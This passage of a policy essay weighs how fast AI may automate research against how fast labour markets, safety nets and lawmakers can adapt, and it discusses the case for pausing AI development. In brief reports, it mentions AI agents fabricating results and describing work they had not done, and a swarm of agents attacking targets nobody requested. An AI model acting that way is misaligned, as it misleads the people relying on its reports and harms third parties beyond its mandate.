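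| 46% | 1.9 times as fast |
| 75% | 4 times as fast |
| 90% | 10 times as fast |
| 99% | 100 times as fast |

Automating nearly half the work less than doubles the pace, and most of the speedup comes from automating the last tenth. Both sides of the joint statement accept this reasoning for the period before strong AGI, but they disagree about whether AI will soon be able to do that last tenth.

Kapoor and Narayanan think that tenth is different in kind. They see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended research, where someone has to decide which questions are worth asking. Ryan Greenblatt's case for a fast takeoff relies on computers being able to check much of AI research, so the two views conflict directly here.

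*别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), the Chinese site Huxiu's version of a story from *Nature*'s publisher, describes how Kapoor's team tested an AI system on open-ended research. The team gave the system, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the questions behind two machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each question. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck and caught some of its own fabrications. But it settled on hypotheses too early, judged its own work too leniently and left much of its time and computing power unused. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results, giving the system two points out of six for one paper and one out of six for the other.

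Other tests from October 2026 also found a large gap. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by Epoch AI of whether leading models could invent a training technique as good as one human researchers had recently published. The models' best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. Sean Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, reports a test in which nine AI agents wrote 135 follow-up papers on open problems in physics, chemistry and other sciences. None of the papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who had proposed the problems, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agents hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted the evidence.

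These results suggest that the systems tested are some way from fully automating AI research, but they can't show how long it will take to get there. Kapoor's experiment covered only two papers, and some researchers thought that better software around the model would have fixed part of the problem. His team plans to repeat such tests with newer models. OpenAI's success rate on shorter tasks doubled in seven months, so low scores may soon rise.

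Narayanan and Kapoor have another reply that doesn't depend on these tests. Even if AI improved its own methods without limit, they argue, companies would still have to build products, and hospitals, courts and factories would still have to learn to use them. Better technical design can't remove these obstacles because they lie outside the AI system. This is a strong argument against expecting automated AI research to replace the world's office workers within a year.

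The slow-adoption argument is a weaker reply to worries about AI takeover, or about a small group using advanced AI to seize power, since neither requires wide adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to trust an AI system with important tasks only after it has done well on minor ones. But AI companies have strong reasons to trust their own systems early, and they already rely on agents more than almost anyone else. In a footnote to the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if recursive self-improvement happened.

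They and *AI 2027* agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, and that governments should watch for it. Surveys of adoption would do little to detect it, because a company could develop such systems before anyone outside could use them.

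## The case for gaining time by slowing AI

Slow adoption protects people only from uses of AI that hospitals, firms or regulators must first adopt or approve. For other uses, institutions might get more time if developers slowed down. Supporters of a slowdown accept that even aligned AI could do enormous damage, but they doubt that researchers and reformers can finish their work before such AI arrives.

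Michael Dickens makes the case most directly in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2025). His "post-alignment problems" are the ways AI could still ruin the future after developers had solved alignment. His list, which he calls incomplete, has eight: misuse, permanent mass unemployment, gradual disempowerment, malevolent people, conflicts that cause vast suffering, the welfare of AI systems, AI that disregards animals, and moral error.

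### Eight problems and one decade

The usual response to such problems is to write a research agenda and pay people to work through it. Dickens argues that this will fail if transformative AI arrives within ten years:

1. Researchers can't tell how much progress they are making on these problems or how much work remains. Similar problems in philosophy have seen very little progress in 300 years.
2. Getting even one of them wrong could be catastrophic.
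3. Most lines of research address only one of them.
4. Researchers might get lucky and solve one in time, but they are extremely unlikely to solve them all.

He concludes that people should look for ways to improve the odds on all the problems together.

Some invented numbers show why the second step matters. Suppose people have a 90% chance of solving each of the eight problems in time, and success with one doesn't affect the others. Their chance of solving all eight is 0.9^8, or 43%. Guaranteeing a solution to one problem would raise that to only 48%, while a pause long enough to give them a 95% chance on each problem would raise it to 66%. A campaign with a one-in-five chance of securing such a pause would do about as much good as guaranteeing a solution to one problem.

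This arithmetic overstates the benefit of the pause if the problems share causes. For instance, a government that spread ownership of AI widely might make progress on unemployment and disempowerment at once.

The problems also differ too much for the argument to cover all of them. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* thought that only moral error and parts of AI welfare were so obscure that nobody could measure progress. To the commenter, the others looked soluble, though some would take political campaigns. Officials could extend unemployment insurance, for example, without a breakthrough in philosophy. For problems like this, the reason for Dickens's conclusion is instead that people take years to agree on reforms they already understand.

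### Why Dickens settles on a pause

Dickens considers four alternatives to ordinary research. One is to study which approach would work best, as his own essay does. He thinks this soon stops being useful, because people eventually have to choose a plan and carry it out.

Another option is to build AI that is about as capable as people, use it to solve the problems, and only then decide whether to build superintelligence. This still requires a pause, which has to begin before AI starts improving itself explosively. Without a pause, all the work would have to fit between the time AI makes people much more productive and the time it controls the future. Dickens thinks that could succeed only if the problems are much easier than they look.

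Developers could also try to steer superintelligence towards solving the problems itself. Dickens doubts that they know how to train AI in philosophy, because nobody can grade the best answers. Experts can tell that Kant is a better philosopher than an undergraduate, but perhaps not whether he is better than Hume. Finding the right answer also doesn't make people act on it. Nearly all moral philosophers agree that factory farming is wrong, but factory farming continues.

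Dickens favors pausing AI development until people know how to handle what comes next, because he has stronger doubts about the alternatives. He argues that companies are at least working on alignment but mostly ignore the other problems, so a pause would help more with those. He admits that a pause may be unachievable and might not help, since most people don't care about AI welfare or wild animals, and an aligned superintelligence might treat both better than humans would.

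In a follow-up, *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, Dickens is still not certain that campaigning for a pause is the best use of effort. A researcher working on inequality and power concentration commented under the original essay that they wanted a global pause but had no idea how to help achieve one. That is a sensible reason for one researcher to keep working on the same topic, even if Dickens is right about what the world should do.

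### Letting AI do the work

Another commenter on Dickens's essay, calebp, replied that if people can solve these problems, human-level AI can solve them too. AI might be worse at philosophy than at tasks that are easy to check, but he expected very powerful systems to be better at it than today's humans almost by definition.

This is a good answer to the claim that the problems are too hard, but a weaker one to the claim that time is short, because Dickens expects AI to become good at AI research before philosophy. If so, superintelligence could arrive before anyone had useful answers from the human-level systems. calebp agreed that people would have to make sure AI actually worked on these problems.

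The follow-up adds a dilemma for anyone who hopes to leave the problems to superintelligence. If a superintelligence's values are fixed, its developers must get moral questions right beforehand. If it is corrigible, meaning it obeys its controllers and lets them change its goals, people could take their time over ethics. But the first person to control it could use it to take over the world, so people would have to deal with misuse and power concentration before building it.

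One commenter argued that this turns the whole list into a single political problem. On this view, an AI that fully shared your values would treat animals, workers and other AI systems as you would want on reflection, so all that matters is whose values the AI is given. Dickens conceded that he had missed this answer, but thought good people had almost no chance of winning a struggle over that. His reply may be too pessimistic about who would win, but it makes power concentration the most urgent item on his list. Someone who accepted his reply could reasonably work on power concentration directly and leave moral philosophy for later.

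### Attempts to slow down in 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a pause but has called for slower progress. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. His later argument for slowing down, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), is mostly about safety. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

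He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. He also writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that more time for public deliberation would be good. But he treats this as an additional benefit of a slowdown that he wants for other reasons.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes developers can build it safely. He also reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He says the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

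A six-week delay in training delays dangerous AI by much less than six weeks, because the company's other research continues. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group suspects that its model slightly underestimates the effect.

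Amodei has also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company may not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. A waiting period applies again with each new model, so it adds up to more than a single late start. Lifland gives these median delays:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
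|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The longer period could help a safety team that needs to study a new model. It would do little for slow institutions, since a regulator on course to finish three years late would still finish more than two and a half years late.

Responding to Amodei's faith in careful engineering, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but says they do not address the economic and social effects.

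In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed going much further. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had set rules for reviewing models. It would also ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for offenders, and commit the country to seeking similar bans abroad. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

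The bill's timing is better than that of a fixed-length pause, because development could not proceed until the agency had finished its rules, however long that took. But the rules could be ready years before the country had prepared for mass unemployment. The bill also defines superintelligence to include AI that only matches people across a broad range of tasks, so it would rule out the plan of building human-level AI first and using it to solve the remaining problems.

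### Whether to wait now or later

People who want to gain time disagree about when it would be most useful. The 2023 essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the thinking behind OpenAI's strategy without fully endorsing it. The argument is that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because safety researchers can then experiment on powerful systems instead of guessing about them, governments tend to regulate what they can already see, and the public can learn to live with AI by using it.

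On this view, slowing down too early can be harmful. If developers stop training large models while chips keep improving, they build up an "overhang" of unused computing power, and AI may leap forward when they resume. One commenter guessed that a six-month pause now would leave about three months less time later. If so, the early pause is worthwhile unless a later month is worth more than twice as much as a month now. Another commenter thought a later month was worth ten times as much for alignment research.

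But an early sprint doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff. As another commenter objected, takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so a company might give up time now without gaining any later.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also favours a late pause. He expects safety work to go fastest in the weeks or months after developers have a system capable of AGI but before they deploy it widely. Progress would stay fast for about another year, then slow once researchers had solved the easier problems. He suggests moving quickly to a system capable of AGI and then being ready to pause briefly.

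For institutions, the best time to pause AI depends on what makes them start work. Suppose a parliament does nothing until AI visibly takes jobs in year three, and then needs seven years to reform unemployment insurance. If the job losses become severe in year five, the reform is five years late. A two-year pause before year three delays both the job losses and the reform, so the reform is still five years late. If the pause begins in year three instead, the reform is only three years late, provided firms don't use the time to automate with the AI they already have. If parliament had started in year one without waiting for job losses, the two pauses would help equally.

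Waiting for a visible problem is also risky, because a pause may no longer be possible by then. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* warns that economic incentives could make a pause harder once AI can do most jobs as well as skilled people. But it acknowledges that voters' anger over job losses could outweigh those incentives.

A writer for the blog Planned Obsolescence would slow AI development now and slow it even more later. This looks like the safest approach for institutions. They could use an early slowdown to set up inspections and train officials, while a later pause would give people time to deal with problems they hadn't foreseen. The approach assumes that an early slowdown wouldn't use up the public's patience. Bostrom worries that it might, if people decide the first pause was pointless.

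### What the delay would buy

Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have done much with the extra time. Studying the models of that time to understand dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The same doubt applies to institutions. A commenter on Dickens's essay noted that at least half a dozen companies and a dozen governments could each afford to hire 10,000 philosophers and social scientists to work on these problems, and none has done so. If they don't spend the money they already have on this work, two more years may not change much.

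Politicians might be easier to persuade than this suggests. A volunteer lobbyist from Arizona, commenting on Dickens's follow-up, said that after his efforts one state legislator had introduced an AI transparency bill and his representative in Congress had quietly come to support a ban on superintelligence. His account suggests that some officials are willing to listen, though he is reporting his own success, and supporting a ban is a much smaller step than reforming a welfare system.

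Rivals limit how long any one company or country can wait. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He thinks the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious about an agreement. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. The American lead might allow months of safety testing, but institutions need years, and only an agreement like the one Lifland proposes would give them that long.

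A pause that doesn't cover everyone could make structural risks worse. *We're Not Ready* warns that campaigners may get a partial pause, in which some countries stop and many researchers move elsewhere. Bostrom adds that governments might exempt military projects. AI work would then become more secretive and less subject to democratic oversight, and it might become easier to use AI in a coup. Strict worldwide enforcement would reduce that danger, but he fears it could lead towards a totalitarian system or turn a temporary pause into a permanent ban.

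Waiting also has a cost in lives. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that superintelligence might cure. Considering only people alive today, he calculates the best wait as

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

Here *p* is the chance that launching superintelligence now would kill everyone, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before a successful launch and *m*₁ after it. Bostrom sets these at 1/40 and 1/1,400, because he assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing. If the formula gives a negative number, the best wait is zero. It gives these results:

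| Risk if launched now | Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | None |
| 20% | 20% | 3.2 years |
| 20% | 90% | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 5% | 18 years |

Waiting is worthwhile when it makes AI safer fairly quickly, or when the risk is already very high. If, as Dickens expects, ten years of research would make little progress on the post-alignment problems, a short pause won't solve them either, and a long one benefits people alive today only if the danger is extreme. The formula fits these problems loosely, since most of them wouldn't kill everyone. But Dickens still has to explain why people would make more progress during a pause than he expects them to make in the next decade.

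The answer changes if future generations count. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the danger of launching advanced AI with the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Suppose another year of preparation raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 81%. The year is then worth taking unless something else has more than about a 1.2% chance of destroying humanity during it. Ordinary deaths no longer decide the matter, so even slow progress in preparation can justify a long wait. Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

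## How quickly labour markets and safety nets absorb displaced workers

Slowing AI would give workers more time to find new jobs, but it would also delay the higher incomes and cheaper goods that AI might bring. Whether that is a good trade depends partly on whether the same amount of automation hurts workers more when it happens quickly. According to *What is really happening to jobs*, a 2026 review from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, a transformation that takes three years is a fundamentally different policy problem from one that takes 20.

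### Three years or twenty

Each month some workers lose their jobs and some unemployed people find one. Let *s* be the share of workers who lose a job and *f* the share of the unemployed who find one. Unemployment settles at the level where the two flows are equal:

*u* = *s* / (*s* + *f*)

If the monthly job-separation rate *s* is 1% and the monthly job-finding rate *f* is 25%, unemployment settles at 3.8%. Suppose AI also eliminates 30% of all jobs at an even pace. That adds 0.125 percentage points to *s* if it takes 20 years and 0.83 points if it takes three.

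| Time over which 30% of jobs disappear | Unemployment if *f* = 25% | Unemployment if *f* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No extra job losses | 3.8% | 9.1% |
| 20 years | 4.3% | 10.1% |
| 3 years | 6.8% | 15.5% |

As long as the unemployed find work at the usual rate, the faster path produces higher unemployment for a shorter time. On either path, a displaced worker spends an average of four months out of work, and the extra unemployment adds up to about one month per member of the workforce. In this model, a faster pace alone concentrates the harm in a shorter period but adds little to the total.

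The result changes if people also find it harder to get hired. With *f* at 10%, the average spell out of work lasts ten months. If *f* falls that far during the three years of rapid automation, the extra unemployment roughly quadruples, to about four months per member of the workforce. Speed also matters more when hiring is weak. Automating over three years instead of 20 adds 2.5 percentage points to unemployment when *f* is 25%, but 5.4 points when it is 10%.

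There are good reasons to expect *f* to fall. If the United States lost 30% of its jobs in three years, about 1.4 million more people than usual would lose their jobs each month. American employers hired about 5.4 million people in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). To absorb the extra displaced workers, they would have to hire about a quarter more people every month while AI was reducing their need for staff.

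Falling demand could make this worse. In the model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), workers are also the firms' customers, so each layoff reduces the firms' combined sales. For example, if there are five equal firms, a layoff might save one of them $5,000 but cut spending on the group's products by $10,000. That firm loses only $2,000 of sales, so it still gains overall, while its rivals lose the other $8,000. All five may therefore automate more than is good for them. The effect is weaker if the people who gain from automation spend their gains on the same products.

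New kinds of work would push *f* back up. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that the technology alone doesn't determine whether automation causes mass unemployment. The outcome depends on whether new tasks appear as fast as old ones disappear. A short timeline makes it harder for new tasks to keep pace, because people need time to think of them, set up firms to do them and train workers.

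### What a slower transition is worth

The unemployment model ignores how much a new job pays. If a welder loses a good job and four months later finds one at half the pay, the model includes only the four months of unemployment. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) studies the lost income instead.

One model divides the economy into "islands", or kinds of work. A new technology lowers wages on some islands and raises them on the others, and workers move between them slowly. The model is fitted to the automation of routine office, sales, factory and transport jobs in the United States after 1985, using evidence that workers in these jobs had 16% slower wage growth by 2007 than similar workers elsewhere. The fit implies that only 2.7% of affected workers moved to unaffected work each year.

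Lehr and Restrepo also assume that about 2% of workers retire each year and that new workers start on an unaffected island. At these rates, about 61% of the original workers would have left the affected jobs after 20 years, but only 13% after three. In a slow transition, much of the adjustment can therefore come from people retiring and young people choosing other careers. A fast transition displaces nearly everyone mid-career, so it does more harm even if the same number of jobs disappear.

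In the model, the incomes of workers in the affected jobs fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000 and recovered by 2025. Over their lifetimes, the loss was equivalent to a 1–3% cut in consumption, while everyone else gained 8%. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best policy would have been a tax on the new technology that started at 7–16% and was then phased out. It would have made the affected workers better off by the equivalent of 2–4% of consumption and everyone else worse off by 1–2%. If workers could save, the best tax would have kept the technology out almost entirely for about five years, giving people time to build up savings and start moving to other work.

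This is a case for slowing the use of a technology rather than its invention. When Lehr and Restrepo simulated the same technology arriving at half the speed, with no tax, overall welfare fell by 0.42%. A modest tax discourages only the uses of automation that were barely worthwhile, and it raises money to share out. Slower invention protects the same workers, but it raises no money and makes every use of the technology less productive for a while. In their model, faster progress always helps if the government sets the best taxes, because it can use a tax to copy the slower path.

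That weakens the case for slowing AI development to protect workers. But the automation of routine jobs took about two decades, and some workers always had better-paid work to move to. Lehr and Restrepo show that faster progress is more likely to help when workers change jobs quickly, their losses are small and the technology improves slowly at first. AI that replaced many kinds of office work in three years would meet none of these conditions, so the 0.42% figure is a poor guide to its effects.

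Beraja and Zorzi (2023), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue for a similar policy for a different reason. Displaced workers often can't borrow against the higher wages they may earn later, so they need income now much more than the long-run gains from automation. Firms ignore this when they decide how much to invest, so they automate too fast even by the standard of economic efficiency. The published version (2025) concludes that the best pace of automation is considerably slower than an unregulated market's.

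A gradual policy can also fail politically. Colombia began opening its economy to imports in 1990 and within two years had cut its effective tariffs from as much as 75% to about 25%. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that it should have kept a quarter of the original protection until 2000, because workers were leaving the exposed industries at only about 3% a year. The rapid cut would have been right only if they had been leaving at 20% a year. The government had planned a gradual reform but feared that opponents would stop it halfway. A temporary tax on AI carries the opposite risk, that the industries it protects will campaign to keep it.

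### The China shock

Economists know most about the mass displacement caused by the rapid growth of Chinese exports to the United States, which began in the 1990s. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) compares American commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. Some zones had many factories that made the same goods as Chinese exporters, and others had few. Import competition levelled off in 2010, so the researchers could follow these places for nearly a decade afterwards.

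Autor and colleagues found that places more exposed to import competition had lower manufacturing employment, total employment and income per person through 2019. Import competition reduced the share of the population working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, which was 55% of the total decline. About 86% of the lost jobs showed up as a fall in the overall employment rate, so other local employers made up for very little of the loss. They concluded that average real income had fallen in a substantial share of commuting zones, even with generous estimates of what consumers saved from cheaper goods.

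Individual workers also lost a lot of income. In an earlier study that Lehr and Restrepo draw on, Autor and other economists used Social Security records to follow people who had worked in industries exposed to Chinese competition in 1991. By 2007 the typical exposed manufacturing worker had lost the equivalent of half a year's pay, compared with workers who faced no such competition. American factories might have been declining for other reasons, so the researchers used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries to isolate the losses caused by competition from China.

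The job losses harmed more than workers' pay. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* links them to fewer marriages, more children in poverty and more deaths from drugs and alcohol, especially among young men.

These results count against the idea that slow change is enough to protect workers. Chinese imports took more than 15 years to peak, and Lehr and Restrepo estimate that they disrupted the jobs of only 1.6% of the American workforce. This shock was small and gradual compared with the 30% example, but the places it hit still hadn't recovered a decade after it stopped growing. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2016) had already observed in *The China shock* that the expected job gains in other industries had yet to appear nationally.

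Job losses from AI may be easier to absorb than those from Chinese imports in one way, because many of the jobs AI can do are in large cities. An accountant there who loses one job has other employers to try, unlike a furniture worker in a town with two factories. But the furniture worker could at least consider office work, which Chinese imports didn't compete with. If AI can do accounting, customer support and paralegal work at the same time, people in each of these jobs lose some of their best alternatives.

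### What AI had done to jobs by late 2026

AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States by the end of 2026. Between 2022 and early 2026, unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, where it can do many of the tasks, and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed. SIEPR also cites census data in which only 5% of firms reported any effect of AI on their employment, with as many reporting gains as losses. Few firms had yet adopted AI widely, though, so these figures show little about the effects of wide adoption.

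The most worrying evidence concerns young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, which handles the payroll for roughly one in six American workers. It found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to less exposed ones, even after controlling for firm-wide changes. More experienced workers in the same occupations saw no such fall.

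Their update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), uses a simpler comparison, by which the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the others. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing the ones they had.

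Critics offered other explanations. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, while others blamed remote work or technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo saw a general "low-hire, low-fire" job market. The timing gives the critics some support, because two studies that SIEPR cites found that hiring in exposed occupations started to fall after the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022 but before ChatGPT came out.

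Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept growing long after interest rates had peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms. It is also largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them. But they acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before people used AI widely, and that national surveys show smaller gaps. When they added more controls to an earlier version of their analysis, the decline became noticeable only in 2024. AI is therefore a plausible cause of the more recent decline, but probably not of its earliest part.

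Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in a national survey. They expected any effect to be clearest in the summer of 2026, when new graduates were looking for work and more employers were using AI. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

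Both findings could be right. A graduate who can't find programming work and takes a hotel job lowers employment in an exposed occupation but isn't unemployed. The 10% growth in less exposed jobs suggests that many young people did something like this. If so, the labour market was still absorbing them, though perhaps into work that paid less or taught them less. By October 2026, employers were also advertising more jobs in fields such as finance and professional services, which *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) describes as vulnerable to AI.

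Call centres are a good place to look for early effects of AI on employment, because chatbots can do much of the work. In the United States, the number of customer service representatives fell about 4%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 by early 2026, according to official figures in the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). The decline began in 2024, as AI was becoming more widespread.

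In the Philippines, however, the call centre industry is still growing. According to Fortune (2026), some researchers think it will stay in business because of AI's weaknesses, and some economists expect AI's strengths to raise employment. The economist Emma Harrington suggests that companies can hire across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle. An American agent could then lose a job to a Filipino agent who uses AI, well before AI can do the whole job alone.

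Call centres also show how an industry can shrink without many layoffs. About 30–45% of the staff at American contact centres leave each year, so Contact Center Pipeline expects employers to need more than 750,000 replacements annually even as total employment falls. A company that stopped hiring could lose nearly a third of its workforce in a year without dismissing anyone. In the unemployment model, *s* would stay about the same while *f* fell, and people looking for their first job would suffer most. The Stanford payroll data show the same pattern.

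### What safety nets need time for

Unemployment insurance usually pays people who have lost a job, in proportion to what they used to earn, so it does little for graduates who have never been hired. To help them, a government would need new eligibility rules and would have to decide whether to help everyone without work or only those harmed by AI.

Identifying the people a technology has harmed is difficult. The American Trade Adjustment Assistance programme offered retraining and extra benefits to workers who lost their jobs because of trade. Lehr and Restrepo describe its process for deciding who qualified as costly, unreliable and subjective. For each dollar of income that workers lost to import competition, the programme's payments rose by less than one cent, and all government benefits together rose by about ten cents. Proving that AI caused a job loss would probably be harder, because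 a vacancy that a firm never advertised is less visible than a factory closure.

General benefits avoid that problem, but much of the money goes to people the technology hasn't harmed. Lehr and Restrepo find that the best response to routine automation therefore includes only a very small expansion of general benefits. If AI displaced 30% of workers, a larger share of the money would reach people it had harmed, and the case for general benefits would be stronger.

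Governments also have to pay for all this, and many rely heavily on taxing wages. Suppose wages are 60% of a country's national income, and the government taxes them at 30% and other income at 15%. It collects 24% of national income. If automation reduces wages to 40% of national income, revenue falls to 21%, just as more people need help. The economy would have to grow by about 14% to bring in as much money as before. AI might well produce that growth, but not necessarily in the same year as the job losses, or in the same country.

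In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, a safety net that relies on the shrinking income tax leaves the government much poorer, but it becomes affordable once the government also taxes the extra profits from automation. *Automation and Taxation* (2021) points out that most older studies of robot taxes simply assume governments will have enough revenue for essential services.

A new tax base takes time to build because officials need a way to measure what they tax. *The AI Layoff Trap* proposes charging each firm for the sales other firms lose to its automation, which would be $8,000 per job in the five-firm example. To collect the tax, officials would have to know how much work each firm had automated. Records of AI spending might help, but firms would have a reason to disguise what they spend. Using the revenue to support displaced workers also involves a trade-off, because generous payments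 may weaken their incentive to retrain.

Much of this work can begin before anyone knows whether the timeline is three years or 20. A government can design a benefit for people without a work history, test the payment system and start collecting data on automation while unemployment is low and workers still have the bargaining power to insist on these steps. Deciding when to start paying is harder, and it depends on detecting displacement early.

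### Signs of trouble

The unemployment rate can stay low even when displaced workers don't find new jobs, because people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed. In November 2026 the American rate fell to 4.0% even though the economy lost 6,000 jobs. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes the fall to people leaving the labour force, which had shrunk by a million over the year. The economist Guy Berger disagrees in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026). He thinks the labour force probably isn't shrinking, and notes that the share of people of prime working age with a job held steady at 80.7%.

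That share is a better guide than the unemployment rate because it falls when people lose jobs, whether they look for work or give up. After the China shock, it would have shown most of the damage in the exposed areas. But a local collapse may not show up in a national figure, so governments would need to track the share by region and occupation too.

A rise in long-term unemployment would be a sign that *f* was falling. In the unemployment model, about 17% of the unemployed have been out of work for at least 27 weeks when *f* is 25%, and about 52% when it is 10%. The actual share was 27.0% in August 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). This is closer to the healthy 17%, and the model probably understates the normal share because some people always take much longer than others to find work. But the measure is slow to respond, because even if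 hiring collapsed overnight, newly unemployed workers wouldn't count as long-term unemployed for six months.

Hiring figures give earlier notice. In October 2026, employers' hires equalled 3.4% of employment. A fall in that rate while layoffs stayed low would suggest that firms were shrinking by not replacing people who left. A general downturn could look the same, so it would help to know whether hiring had fallen most in the occupations where AI does the most work. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) include a dashboard, updated monthly, that tracks employment by age and exposure to AI. The clearest bad sign there would be the gap among young workers spreading to people in their thirties and forties, who have more dependants and less time to start again.

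None of these measures would capture workers who quickly found new jobs at much lower pay, and much of the loss from routine automation took that form. To measure such losses, statisticians have to follow the same people's earnings for years. They could publish early results within months of a layoff, but only if they had already linked the tax and payroll records.

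## How quickly democracies make and enforce rules

With better earnings records, a government would see sooner that workers were losing out, but it would still have to act. Democracies vary widely in how quickly they do so. In March 2020 the United States Congress passed three pandemic relief laws, the last worth nearly $2 trillion. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the last of its rules for high-risk systems will not apply until August 2028.

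### The AI Act in dates

The European Commission's official guide, *AI Act*, calls the Act the first comprehensive AI law in the world. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software that sorts job applications, scores credit or marks exams.

The table combines dates from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, with a rough measure of how much AI advanced over the same period. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long software tasks take human experts, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled every 207 days since 2019, from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for its o3. The last column assumes the same rate throughout.

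| Step | Date | Years since proposal | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU publishes the final law | July 2024 | 3.2 | 50-fold |
| First bans apply | February 2025 | 3.8 | 100-fold |
| Rules for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 4.3 | 190-fold |
| Original date for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | 5.3 | 640-fold |
| New date for those systems | December 2027 | 6.6 | 3,300-fold |
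| New date for high-risk AI inside products | August 2028 | 7.3 | 7,400-fold |

The last two rows are projections, and recent progress may have been faster than the table assumes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a jump in time horizon from about five hours to about 12 between two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. These measurement problems create a difficulty for any law that ties a company's duties to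 what its model can do.

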